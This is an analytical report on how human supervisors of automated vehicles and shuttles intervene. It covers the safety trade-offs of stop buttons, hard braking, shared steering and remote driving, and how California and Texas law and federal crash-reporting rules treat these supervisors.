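The rise in interventions contrasts with the worry that supervisors become complacent with experience. The likely reason is that this shuttle made mistakes often enough for attendants to keep learning from them, whereas a robotaxi monitor may rarely see one. The Fairfax attendants also drove the same short route repeatedly, so they could remember a troublesome corner. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes similar learning in another project, where operators came to recognise patterns in the malfunctions and took manual control before they happened.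 The paper relies on the operators' observations because the manufacturer refused to release its operating data.

These counts do not measure how many crashes attendants prevented. Hong and colleagues identified 41 safety-critical events and no crashes, but many of the soft stops only spared passengers a harder stop. The reviewers chose most of the video by looking for stops and circumventions, so they would probably have missed any hazard that neither the attendant nor the software responded to. The data cover one shuttle that ran four hours a day, four days a week, in pandemic traffic.

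Traffic-signal conflicts occurred at least once a week. Pressing stop during one would have left the shuttle in the path of crossing traffic, so it was better to keep going. None became safety-critical, but they show that a slow vehicle can regularly be somewhere it should not stop.

### Working conditions aboard

Designers have often treated the attendant as temporary. *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator* (2024) reports interviews with nine attendants from three projects in and around Hamburg. All three projects had added the attendant's workspace after the vehicle was designed. The attendants complained mainly about ergonomics, physical demands and the difficulty of understanding what the system was doing. The last complaint matters most for interventions, because an attendant who cannot tell why the shuttle has slowed cannot easily judge whether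 to override it.

Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, found similar problems in several American cities. Attendants had to keep twisting in poorly cushioned seats to see around the shuttle, and the awkward height of the display made their inputs less accurate. In one location with complex traffic, frequent manual interventions left attendants mentally and physically tired.

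Sleepiness seems to be a smaller problem for shuttle attendants than one might expect, at least in the one study that measured it over time. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* followed attendants for two months. They had slept less than six hours before 27% of their shifts, but reported high sleepiness in only 1%. The study had eight participants, and an attendant who does not feel sleepy can still miss a hazard.

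### Moving supervision to a control room

Some companies have tried to do without the attendant. In February 2025, French authorities permitted WeRide, a Chinese company, to test a shuttle near Valence with nobody aboard. Results on how well remote staff catch such a shuttle's errors are hard to find. Other shuttles still carry an attendant. The experiments in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) used an EasyMile shuttle in Germany with a legally required safety operator.

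Fox and Martelaro also watched remote staff in a control room that supported shuttles with attendants. Each person monitored several shuttles, often with more than ten windows open. Urgent alerts appeared in one tab, with no sound. The emergency call button inside the shuttles connected passengers to an overseas support centre instead of the local team. Staff sometimes diagnosed faults from photographs that attendants sent.

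Sound alerts and a better call button would be cheap to add, but they would help only with problems that somebody or something reports. To catch an unreported failure, a remote supervisor has to be watching the right screen. A supervisor who divides their time equally among five shuttles watches each one for 12 seconds a minute. This may be enough to help a shuttle stuck behind a parked van, but not to stop one that is about to hit a pedestrian.

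### From 12 mph to 40 mph

The Las Vegas attendant had 11 s. A car at 40 mph covers almost 200 m in that time. If the supervisor takes 3 s to pick up a controller and switch to manual mode, the car travels 54 m before the supervisor gives any command. This is slightly more than the distance it needs to stop with the 1.5 s delay used earlier. A hand-held controller therefore cannot replace a steering wheel in a moving car, but like the Cybercab's touchscreen controls, it could move a stationary car out of danger.

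Shuttle attendants also have reason to stop gently because their passengers may stand or sit without a belt. Robotaxi passengers should be belted, so a monitor can order much harder braking with less risk to them. The danger from traffic behind the vehicle also differs. The Fairfax shuttle averaged 6 to 8 mph on roads with a 25 mph limit, which tempted drivers to overtake illegally and cut in. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Safety Considerations Associated with Driverless Shuttles* (2025) recommends a higher speed and clearer messages on the back of the vehicle. A robotaxi that keeps up with traffic should provoke less overtaking, but the drivers behind it are going faster when it stops suddenly.

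The lesson about the horn applies at any speed. In six of the Tesla crashes in Austin, another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi, and a monitor in the passenger seat could not easily reach the horn on the steering wheel. A second horn button beside the stop control would let the monitor warn a driver reversing towards the car, without giving the monitor any control over the car's movement.

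## When does the intervention itself cause harm?

Sounding the horn needlessly does almost no harm, but a needless stop can injure the people aboard or cause a rear-end collision. A supervisor who takes over driving can also hit something the software would have avoided.

### Missed hazards and needless stops

Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions on uncertain evidence. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for problems such as telling a radar echo from noise, but it also applies to a supervisor watching a pedestrian at the kerb. The theory represents the supervisor's impression of danger as a number, which is higher on average in situations that would end in a crash. The numbers for harmless and dangerous situations overlap because some harmless pedestrians step forward abruptly and some who are about to cross look calm.

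The supervisor acts when the number exceeds a threshold. Acting on a real hazard is a hit, and ignoring one is a miss. Acting on a harmless situation is a false alarm. If the numbers in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless situations average 0, then

P(hit) = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

P(false alarm) = 1 − Φ(c)

where c is the threshold, d′ is the average number for real hazards, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A supervisor with a larger d′ is better at telling real hazards from harmless situations.

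Suppose a fleet's supervisors face 10,000 doubtful situations, of which only 10 would end in a crash if nobody acted. Let d′ be 3, and assume that a stop always prevents the crash:

| Threshold | Crashes prevented, out of 10 | Needless stops | Needless stops per crash prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 227 | 27 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 1,585 | 162 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 prevents 3.4 more crashes and adds 214 needless stops, about 63 for each extra crash prevented. Lowering it again to 1 prevents only 1.4 more crashes and adds nearly 1,360 needless stops, about 1,000 for each extra crash prevented. Harmless situations outnumber real hazards by 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many needless stops.

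Needless stops can also cause crashes. If one in 500 leads to a crash as bad as those the supervisors are trying to prevent, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 still prevents more crashes (3.4) than it causes (about 0.4). Lowering it further, from 2 to 1, causes more crashes (2.7) than it prevents (1.4).

The best threshold depends on C and N, the costs of a crash and of a needless intervention in the earlier formula:

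c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(999 × N/C)

If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, as before, the best threshold is about 2.3, and supervisors prevent 77% of the crashes. If complaints from managers make needless stops ten times as bad for the supervisors, the best threshold for the supervisors rises to 3.0, and they prevent only 48% of the crashes.

Changing the threshold only exchanges one type of error for the other. To reduce misses without adding false alarms, a company has to help supervisors tell dangerous situations from safe ones, perhaps with a better view or a display of the car's planned path. If that raised d′ from 3 to 4, supervisors with a threshold of 2 would prevent 9.8 of the 10 crashes and still make 227 needless stops.

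Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for safety drivers or monitors. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* gives some idea of what sets a driver's threshold, based on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Level 2 systems. Many switched the automation off before it had made any mistake, because they expected it to fail and trusted their own driving more. Some did so because a passenger was uncomfortable or because they wanted to avoid angering other drivers.

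### What hard braking does to the people aboard

Injury records from Waymo's and Zoox's test fleets show that abrupt stops can hurt the people aboard. The automated driving system braked in these cases, not the supervisor, but a stop button that triggers equally hard braking would have a similar effect.

Records that TechCrunch obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, include at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* lists sprains, back pain and whiplash, and says some of the Waymo injuries happened at service depots. Both articles relay the same investigation, so they do not confirm each other.

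Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Hard braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. In what seems to be a separate case, SlashGear reports that a driver needed 175 days off after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. That stop may well have been necessary, so even a correct intervention can seriously injure someone aboard.

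Zoox's drivers described repeated hard braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist. Some stops followed what they called a "nogo" event, in which an internal fault shuts down the whole automated system. One Zoox employee said these shutdowns cause extremely abrupt braking, even at high speed. An independent emergency brake that always applied full force would jolt the people aboard just as hard, even when someone pressed the button only because they were unsure.

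In response, Waymo cited tens of millions of miles driven with human operators, and Zoox called its injuries minimal compared with millions of test miles. Injuries per mile would be a reasonable measure of a test driver's risk at work, but judging a stop control requires the number of injuries per hard stop. Neither company seems to have published how often its cars brake hard.

The records leave out passengers because Zoox reports only its employees' injuries to OSHA, according to SlashGear. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that passengers do experience sudden stops. They may be less prepared for one than a test driver who is watching the road. On the Columbus shuttle, a passenger fell from her seat when the software braked at only 7 mph. A monitor who presses a stop button can brace for the stop, but the passengers get no warning. An automatic spoken warning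 would help with a gentle stop but come too late for a hard one.

### Collisions from behind

Hard braking also endangers the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 40 mph and the one in front brakes to a halt at 7 m/s². If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay of 1.5 s, they need a gap of 27 m to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of 6 m is enough, because the driver behind can make up for the delay by braking harder than the car in front.

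Many drivers follow more closely than 27 m. At 40 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 18 m. That driver could stop safely behind the gently braking car but would hit the hard-braking car at a closing speed of about 23 mph. Hard braking is still clearly better when there is an obstacle ahead, but without one it only creates a risk of being hit from behind.

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two reports of motorcycles hitting its vehicles from behind when they braked suddenly, according to The Washington Times (2024). Zoox recalled its vehicles in 2025 and says it fixed the software defect. But its test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

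Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined dozens of crashes from a period when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, it was almost always by being too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A supervisor who can only stop the car, and does so whenever in doubt, would tend to make the same kind of mistake.

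Rates of rear-end collisions per hard stop are hard to find, so it is unclear from these cases whether the chance is nearer one in 100 or one in 100,000. In the signal detection example, a threshold of 1 would cause more crashes than it prevented if the rate were one in 100, because the 1,585 needless stops would cause about 16 crashes to prevent 10. At one in 100,000, those stops would cause almost none.

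A car is still a hazard once it has stopped. A safety driver can accelerate away on realising that nothing is wrong, and can also cut short needless braking by the software. Most drivers in the phantom-braking experiment, however, did not do so before the car had stopped. A monitor with only a stop button can do neither, so false alarms are another reason to let monitors cancel a stop.

### Steering too much, or against the software

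A safety driver who steers instead of braking avoids most of these problems but may steer badly. The same turn of the wheel has a much stronger effect at high speed. In a simple geometric model, the lateral acceleration is

a_lat = v² × δ/L

where δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians and L is the distance between the front and rear axles. Take a car with L = 2.9 m, in which turning the steering wheel by 30 degrees turns the front wheels by 2 degrees. The lateral acceleration is 1.5 m/s² at 25 mph, 3.8 m/s² at 40 mph and about 10 m/s² at 65 mph, which is more than dry asphalt allows. Real cars respond less sharply at high speed than this model implies, but a startled driver who has not steered for an hour could still easily turn the wheel too far and then overcorrect.

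Measurements of how steadily safety drivers steer after an unwarned takeover are hard to find. There is better evidence on a related problem, in which the driver and the software turn the same wheel in different directions. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports a driving simulator study of this problem with 48 people aged 20 to 30.

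Participants steered a car that travelled at a constant 60 km/h (37 mph). Now and then a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane and stopped 17 m ahead, leaving about one second to avoid it. The automation then swerved left by itself. The researchers had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and that the automation would always help, and divided them into three groups of 16:

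- With a soft wheel, drivers could fairly easily overpower the automation.
- With a stiff wheel, the automation pushed back about three times as strongly.
- With a disconnected wheel, the car ignored the driver's steering during the automatic swerve, although the driver could still feel the wheel move.

Each participant met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly, which makes 128 per group. In a final drive, half of each group met an obstacle for which the automation did nothing. For the other half, it swerved towards oncoming traffic although the lane was clear. The numbers of collisions were:

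| Steering wheel | Automation swerved correctly | Automation did nothing | Automation swerved wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Stiff | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With the soft wheel, drivers spoiled nearly a quarter of the swerves that would have avoided the obstacle. But they also prevented most of the collisions when the automation swerved wrongly, which drivers with the stiff wheel almost never managed. Some stiff-wheel drivers said they had recognised the error but could not overpower the automation in time. When the automation did nothing, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147).

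Whether the driver's influence reduces collisions depends on how often the software is wrong. Excluding cases where the software does nothing, the soft and stiff wheels have equal collision rates when about 26% of the automatic swerves are wrong. Below that, the stiff wheel leads to fewer collisions. This estimate is rough because only eight people in each group experienced a wrong swerve, and none of the participants could brake.

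A few cars in the stiff-wheel group also ran beyond the edge of the road during correct swerves. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that these drivers resisted the automation at first, then saw the obstacle and let go, so the automation's strong push carried the car too far.

These participants were driving when the automation intervened, whereas a safety driver supervises while the automation drives. But a safety driver who grips the wheel can interfere with a correct swerve in the same way. In cars that hand over control when the driver turns the wheel, as Uber's did, a startled driver who grips it might end the manoeuvre halfway.

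A moving steering wheel can also injure the driver. SlashGear describes a Waymo test car that began reversing without warning. The wheel spun quickly, caught the test driver's hand and bent it until the driver heard a crack. Resting the hands lightly on the wheel, or holding them just beside it, may reduce this risk and the risk of interfering with a swerve, but may also slightly slow the driver's response.

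Like the drivers whose wheel was disconnected, a monitor in the passenger seat cannot steer, and so can neither spoil a correct swerve by steering nor steer out of a wrong one. An independent brake might still spoil a swerve on a wet road, because full braking could use up the grip that the tyres need for turning.

### Does sharing control help?

A car can combine the driver's commands with the software's for a while before handing over full control. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a simulator with 32 drivers aged 22 to 34, on an urban road with traffic at 30 to 50 km/h. The car followed another vehicle automatically until the automation failed and asked the driver to take over. The vehicle ahead braked at 9.8 m/s², either one second after the request or, in the urgent version, at the same moment.

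In some drives, participants had full control. In others, the car averaged their steering and pedal inputs with prerecorded inputs from an experienced driver, which stood in for the automation. The minimum time to collision was longer on average with shared control in both versions (p = 0.024 and, in the urgent version, p = 0.044). Two other measures, of how long and how severely the car was in danger, did not improve significantly.

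In the urgent version, Zhou and colleagues counted 26 drivers who kept a clearly larger margin with shared control than with full control, five who did about equally well either way, and one who did clearly worse. Yet several drivers crashed with shared control. Some of them may also have crashed, or nearly crashed, with full control, which would put them among the five whose margin hardly changed.

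Zhou and colleagues link poor results to mental workload. The driver who did clearly worse reported a much higher workload with shared control, but one person is too few to establish the link. Drivers also tended to brake later with shared control, perhaps because they expected the car to help. A more basic weakness of a fixed half share is that if the automation has missed the hazard and is not braking, averaging the inputs could halve the driver's braking and so double the braking distance.

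For a safety driver, shared control therefore looks more promising when the software has a fault it can detect than when it has misread the road. If it has misread the road, the driver needs to be able to overrule it completely. A second brake pedal would be a simpler way to share control, because the monitor would control the braking while the software kept steering. Neither experiment tested this.

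### Crashes under remote driving

When a car is stuck and the monitor aboard has no driving controls, somebody else has to move it. Tesla has reported three crashes in which that person was a remote operator. Electrek gives the following details:

- In July 2025, the ADS would not move forward and the monitor requested support. The operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
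- In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, in the Houston crash mentioned earlier, the car went onto a grassy slope before it hit the tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla described the stump as hidden.

A stop-only role therefore does not remove the risk of bad manual driving. It may pass the driving to someone who sees the scene through cameras and cannot feel the car move. The network also adds a delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car covers 1.2 m in that time, while it needs about 7 m to stop, assuming the usual response time of 1.5 s. The delay alone is unlikely to explain why an operator hit a fence or a barricade. A poor view or a wrong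 command seems a more likely cause.

The monitors aboard in the first two crashes might have been able to stop the cars, since they could see out of the windows. But they had just handed the problem to a remote operator and may have assumed that the operator could see the obstacle. Tesla seems not to have said whether a monitor's stop control works during remote driving. The control should work then, because a second person who can stop the car is most useful when the remote operator has a restricted view.

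In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and they gave different answers on remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, which do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration. Tesla described remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot drive faster than 10 mph. All three crashes happened below 10 mph, although Tesla did not state when it introduced the limit. Such a limit makes collisions less severe but does not prevent them, as the 2 mph collision with a tree stump shows.

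According to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026, its remote staff advise the automated driving system (ADS) but do not drive, and they do not watch cars continuously. About 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, so they could hardly have watched every car. They respond only when the ADS sends a question, usually within seconds, and the ADS keeps driving while it waits. Waymo also wrote that these requests are not meant to help avoid an imminent collision, which the ADS must handle by itself.

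Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote that nobody had used this tool outside training. It gives the employee far fewer ways to make a mistake than Tesla's remote driving does, but it would help little on a winding dead-end road.

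Remote advice can also lead a car into error. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo designs its ADS to refuse unsafe suggestions, but it can refuse only those it identifies as unsafe. When the software requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, it may also have difficulty checking the answer.

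Tesla's three crashes and Waymo's school bus incident do not show how often remote intervention fails. Crash reports leave out every car that a remote operator moved without hitting anything, which explains Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision. All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. Tesla did tell him that it logs all remote actions, so it presumably has the data to calculate a failure rate.

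## What do laws and standards require of the supervisor?

Most of the fleets described so far drove in the United States. State law there sets out who must be aboard an automated vehicle, and a federal order specifies which crashes a company must report. California has detailed rules for the person in the driver's seat, while Texas has almost none for anyone aboard. Neither state has written rules for a passenger-seat monitor with a stop button.

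### California's test driver

California replaced its rules for automated vehicles in 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced their approval on 28 April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the text in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company may test with a driver only if that person:

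- is in the driver's seat, watches the road, supervises both the vehicle and its software, and can take over and drive immediately;
- has held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt anyone, and has no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years;
- knows the software's limitations and has completed the company's training, which must include behind-the-wheel instruction and practice in recovering from hazardous situations;
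- obeys traffic law even while the software is driving, except when safety requires otherwise.

The California DMV defines the driver's seat as any sitting or standing position inside the vehicle from which a person can perform the whole driving task, including steering, braking, accelerating and sounding the horn. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department had come across drivers who stood. A shuttle attendant holding a controller could therefore count as a test driver. The Las Vegas attendant probably would not have, because he did not have his controller to hand. Under the same definition, a passenger seat with its own steering wheel and pedals might qualify, but one with only a stop button or a second brake pedal would not.

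The exception to traffic law also assumes that the supervisor can steer. The DMV added it so that a driver could make an evasive manoeuvre to protect a pedestrian or cyclist, for instance by crossing a solid line.

The old rule on attention required the driver either to be in physical control of the vehicle or to be actively monitoring it and able to take over. The DMV replaced physical control with "situational awareness", which fits a job that is mostly watching. But it kept the word "or", so the sentence on its own would allow a driver who is aware of the traffic but unable to take over. The definition of a test driver rules this out by requiring the ability to take over in every case.

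California's test-driver sections do not mention hand position, gaze cameras or a second person in the car. They limit working hours only for drivers of goods vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more. The voluntary AVSC practice described earlier goes further on most of these points. California thus requires drivers to pay attention but leaves companies to check that they do. On the night of the Tempe crash, Uber's driver would have met California's requirements for seat, controls and training.

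The California DMV could still raise the issue of test drivers' attention when it reviews a company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Companies now have to describe their safety case even for testing with a driver. However, none of the safety case elements that the DMV listed in 2025 deals specifically with whether the test driver is watching the road.

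### When the supervisor leaves the driver's seat

To test with nobody in the driver's seat, a company needs a separate driverless permit. The rules on test drivers' attention, driving records and training then no longer apply. Other requirements take their place, and most of them concern the vehicle and its remote support:

- The company must certify that the software meets SAE International's description of Level 4 or Level 5.
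- It must explain how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, and how it stops if the software cannot manage even that.
- It must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and its communication link.
- It must first have driven 50,000 miles in automated mode with a test driver, on roads throughout the area and conditions it has chosen. For heavy goods vehicles the figure is 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be outside California.

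The test miles are useful evidence, but 50,000 of them are too few to establish that dangerous errors are rare. If the software made no dangerous errors over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as one every 16,700 miles (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After 500,000 miles without a dangerous error, that limit would be one every 167,000 miles. The count also depends on drivers noticing the errors or the company finding them later in its recordings.

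A company that moves its supervisor to the passenger seat therefore has to prove more about the car and less about the supervisor. That makes sense if the car can drive without help. But if the company keeps a supervisor aboard because it isn't yet sure the car can, the supervisor's attention still matters, and California has no standard for it.

The monitor also fits none of the DMV's categories. Someone in the passenger seat without driving controls is not a test driver, and they are not a passenger either, because the DMV's definition of a passenger excludes anyone who monitors the vehicle. The nearest category is the remote assistant, a person "not physically located in the driver's seat" who advises the software or alerts it that it needs to stop safely. Read literally, that could include someone in the passenger seat, but the DMV elsewhere describes remote support as the work of a "remotely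 located human".

The table compares the four roles, assuming that a monitor does not count as a remote assistant:

| | Test driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant | Passenger-seat monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required control | Whole driving task | Must be able to stop the vehicle in its lane | Must be able to stop the vehicle in its lane | None |
| Individual state permit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
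| Driving record | Clean record | Clean record | Valid licence | None |
| Training | Software's limits, defensive driving | Each assigned driving task | Each type of request | None |
| Fatigue | Hours limits for heavy goods vehicles | Company describes its precautions; hours limits for heavy goods vehicles | None | None |

California requires a stop command for a remote assistant, who may be miles away, but not for a monitor in the vehicle who can see the road. It also doesn't require the command to work independently of the software. In the 2025 proposal, a remote assistant could "provide a command" to reach a minimal risk condition. After companies objected that the definition did not match SAE International's, the DMV changed it so that the assistant alerts the software instead. An alert is of little use if the computer has frozen, although the assistant must still be able to stop the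 vehicle by some means.

Requirements for driving records and permits depend on how much of the driving a person can do. This makes sense for preventing bad driving, but not for preventing inattention.

Unlike Beijing in 2022, California has no separate permit stage for passenger-seat supervisors, but the DMV could impose a similar arrangement case by case. If it restricts a company's permit, it can require a test driver or "support personnel" in the vehicle. The regulations do not define support personnel, so a monitor with a stop button might satisfy that requirement.

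### Texas requires nobody aboard

Texas does not require the monitors that Tesla used in Austin. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, allows an automated vehicle to drive itself whether or not a human driver is present. Its automated-vehicle provisions do not mention a monitor, a seat or a stop control. The bill's struck-out text shows that the previous law also allowed the vehicle to operate without a human aboard, so Tesla could have opened its service in June 2025 without monitors.

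The new law does regulate commercial services that run without a human driver. Operators need an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) and must give the state a plan for how emergency services should deal with the vehicle. The requirements took effect on 28 May 2026, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles*. Operating without an authorisation is a criminal offence, and each day is a separate offence. Personal use is exempt, according to a TxDMV handout for police.

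It is unclear whether a monitor with a stop button counts as a human driver. The Texas Legislature defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle "who controls all or part of" the driving task, which includes braking and monitoring the road. A company could argue that its monitor controls part of the task by watching the road and holding a stop button. The opposing argument is that the software controls everything until the monitor presses the button. Whether a company with monitors aboard needs an authorisation depends on which interpretation is correct.

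In practice a company would gain little from that argument, because an authorisation is easy to get. The company, or the maker of the vehicle or software, has to state in writing that each vehicle:

- can obey traffic law and complies with federal safety standards;
- has a recording device;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the software fails;
- has registration and insurance.

TxDMV must approve any complete application, and the authorisation does not expire. The company does not have to submit test results, meet a minimum mileage or describe how it trains supervisors.

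The Texas DMV can restrict or suspend an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused serious injury or is likely to, but it must first give the company a reasonable period to fix the problem. It can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork. The California DMV can impose immediate restrictions, including an order to put someone back in the vehicle, when testing poses an imminent hazard.

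Texas also does not fine the supervisor for traffic violations that occur while the software is engaged. The law treats the software as the vehicle's operator, and any citation goes to the owner or the authorised company, which gives the company a direct reason to prevent violations. In California, a test driver must obey traffic law even when the software is driving.

Two arguments support the Texan approach. No experiment has compared a stop button with full manual control, so legislators would have to guess which one to require. A company can also change its arrangements faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the company has a financial interest in removing its supervisors early, and in Texas no official has to agree that the software is ready.

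### Does the seat bring a car under federal crash reporting?

Companies must report far more crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) than crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the requirements, which apply if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end:

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
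|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000, with no other vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

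The classification therefore strongly affects a company's public crash record. The Tesla that backed into a pole in Austin at 1 mph appears in the federal data because Tesla reported the system as an ADS. Under Level 2 rules, Tesla presumably would not have reported that crash or the ones involving the chain and the kerb.

The order's definition of an ADS does not depend on where anyone sits. A system is an ADS if it can do the whole driving task, "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". A prototype also counts if its developer intends the finished system to be an ADS. McDee's account of Tesla's robotaxis suggests that moving a supervisor to the passenger seat turned a Level 2 system into an ADS, but the definitions do not support this. If the move had changed the system's classification, it would also have triggered the stricter reporting.

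Where the supervisor sits can still be evidence of a car's automation level. Level 2 requires a human to be driving, and a company can hardly claim that when the driver's seat is empty and the only supervisor cannot steer. Moving the supervisor to the passenger seat made it very difficult to call the Austin cars Level 2, but the order would already have covered them as prototypes if Tesla intended the system to drive by itself.

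By the same reasoning, putting a monitor back behind the wheel for motorway trips, as Tesla did in September 2025, does not turn an ADS into driver assistance. Tesla reported Cybercab crashes under Level 2 because a driver was at the wheel. If those cars were running an early version of the robotaxi software, the prototype rule seems to make these ADS crashes. Tesla might answer that it was testing the driver-assistance software it sells to customers, and outsiders cannot check because the crash narratives are redacted.

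NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that companies had reported Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, and said it was working with them to correct the data. It says the rules for ADS are stricter because these systems are more automated and there may be nobody driving. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But the order only covers reporting, so it imposes no duties on the supervisor.

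California likewise classifies a car by what its designers intend. The old rules excluded driver assistance that needed a person's constant control or monitoring. California DMV (2025) struck out this exclusion in its proposed text, and the final rules cover any vehicle capable of operating at Level 3 or above, or designed with that goal. A company therefore cannot avoid the testing rules just by keeping a driver at the wheel to monitor the car, although ordinary Level 2 systems remain outside them. In doubtful cases, the DMV may use the company's own demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage.

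### The evidence behind the rules

The California DMV justifies its requirements for test drivers mainly by its own experience. In the relevant parts of its statement, it refers to "the department's experience with regulating the testing of autonomous vehicles" or says that a requirement is essential for safety, but cites no experiment on takeovers or attention and no comparison of drivers with different training.

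The DMV's experience has some value because the agency has overseen testing since 2014 and has seen many companies' reports, but it cannot isolate the effect of a single rule. For instance, a clean driving record is evidence that someone drives well, but not that they can supervise a car that drives itself. Practice in recovering from hazardous situations has a more obvious purpose, but the DMV gives no evidence of how much it helps or how often a driver should repeat it.

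For the safety case, the DMV relies on AVSC's best practices. These draw on the industry's knowledge, but some of the guidance, such as the figures for breaks, is based on consensus rather than measurements. AVSC gives no guidance on a stop-only role, which its definition of a test driver excludes, as California's does. SAE International's practice for road tests incorporates AVSC's content, so it does not provide independent support.

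The DMV's most concrete evidence is about cars that stop in the wrong place: reports from 2021 and 2022 of automated vehicles stranded on public roads, and a federal investigation of Cruise that began in December 2022. Remote staff resolved many of these stops, but the company sometimes had to fetch the car. The DMV therefore added a definition of vehicle immobilisation and plans to collect data on it.

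According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the definition covers only vehicles operating without a driver, and includes cases where a person has to drive the vehicle away. If a passenger-seat monitor stops a car and the software then cannot continue, the car could fall under the definition. These reports could provide the first regular count of how often driverless cars get stuck, one of the main risks of relying on a stop command.

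There is less to examine in Texas because the automated-vehicle provisions of its law contain no findings or studies, and TxDMV's rules mostly implement what the legislature had already decided.

### What developers objected to

The DMV first proposed requiring an individual permit for every remote assistant because of their "critical role", but dropped the requirement after developers objected. Developers argued that assistants only give guidance while the software keeps driving, and that the permit exists so the state can check the records of people who drive. The DMV agreed, and added that permits for staff who often change jobs would be an unnecessary burden. Assistants still need training and certification for each type of request.

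The objection is fair as far as driving records go, but it is weaker as an argument about risk, because an assistant can mislead a car without touching its controls, as in the Waymo school bus incident. Training probably protects against this better than a permit does, so the compromise seems reasonable.

Companies also objected to explaining in writing what caused each "braking event", which they would have had to review by hand. The DMV dropped that requirement but kept the reports. A company that applies for a driverless permit must submit its braking events from the previous year. If the state publishes these data, researchers could begin to compare injuries with the number of hard stops. However, the reports cover only braking in automated mode, so they exclude stops by a safety driver who has already taken over.

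For anyone studying supervisors, the most important change is that companies no longer have to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automation switches off or a driver takes over. They used to report even precautionary ones. The industry opposed an expansion of this reporting, arguing that other measures were more directly connected with safety, and the DMV accepted the argument and ended the requirement. A company now reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the software from driving reliably.

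A good argument for the change is that a careful driver who takes over whenever in doubt produces more disengagements than a careless one, so the old figures could make the safer company look worse. They may also have given managers a reason to discourage supervisors from intervening early.

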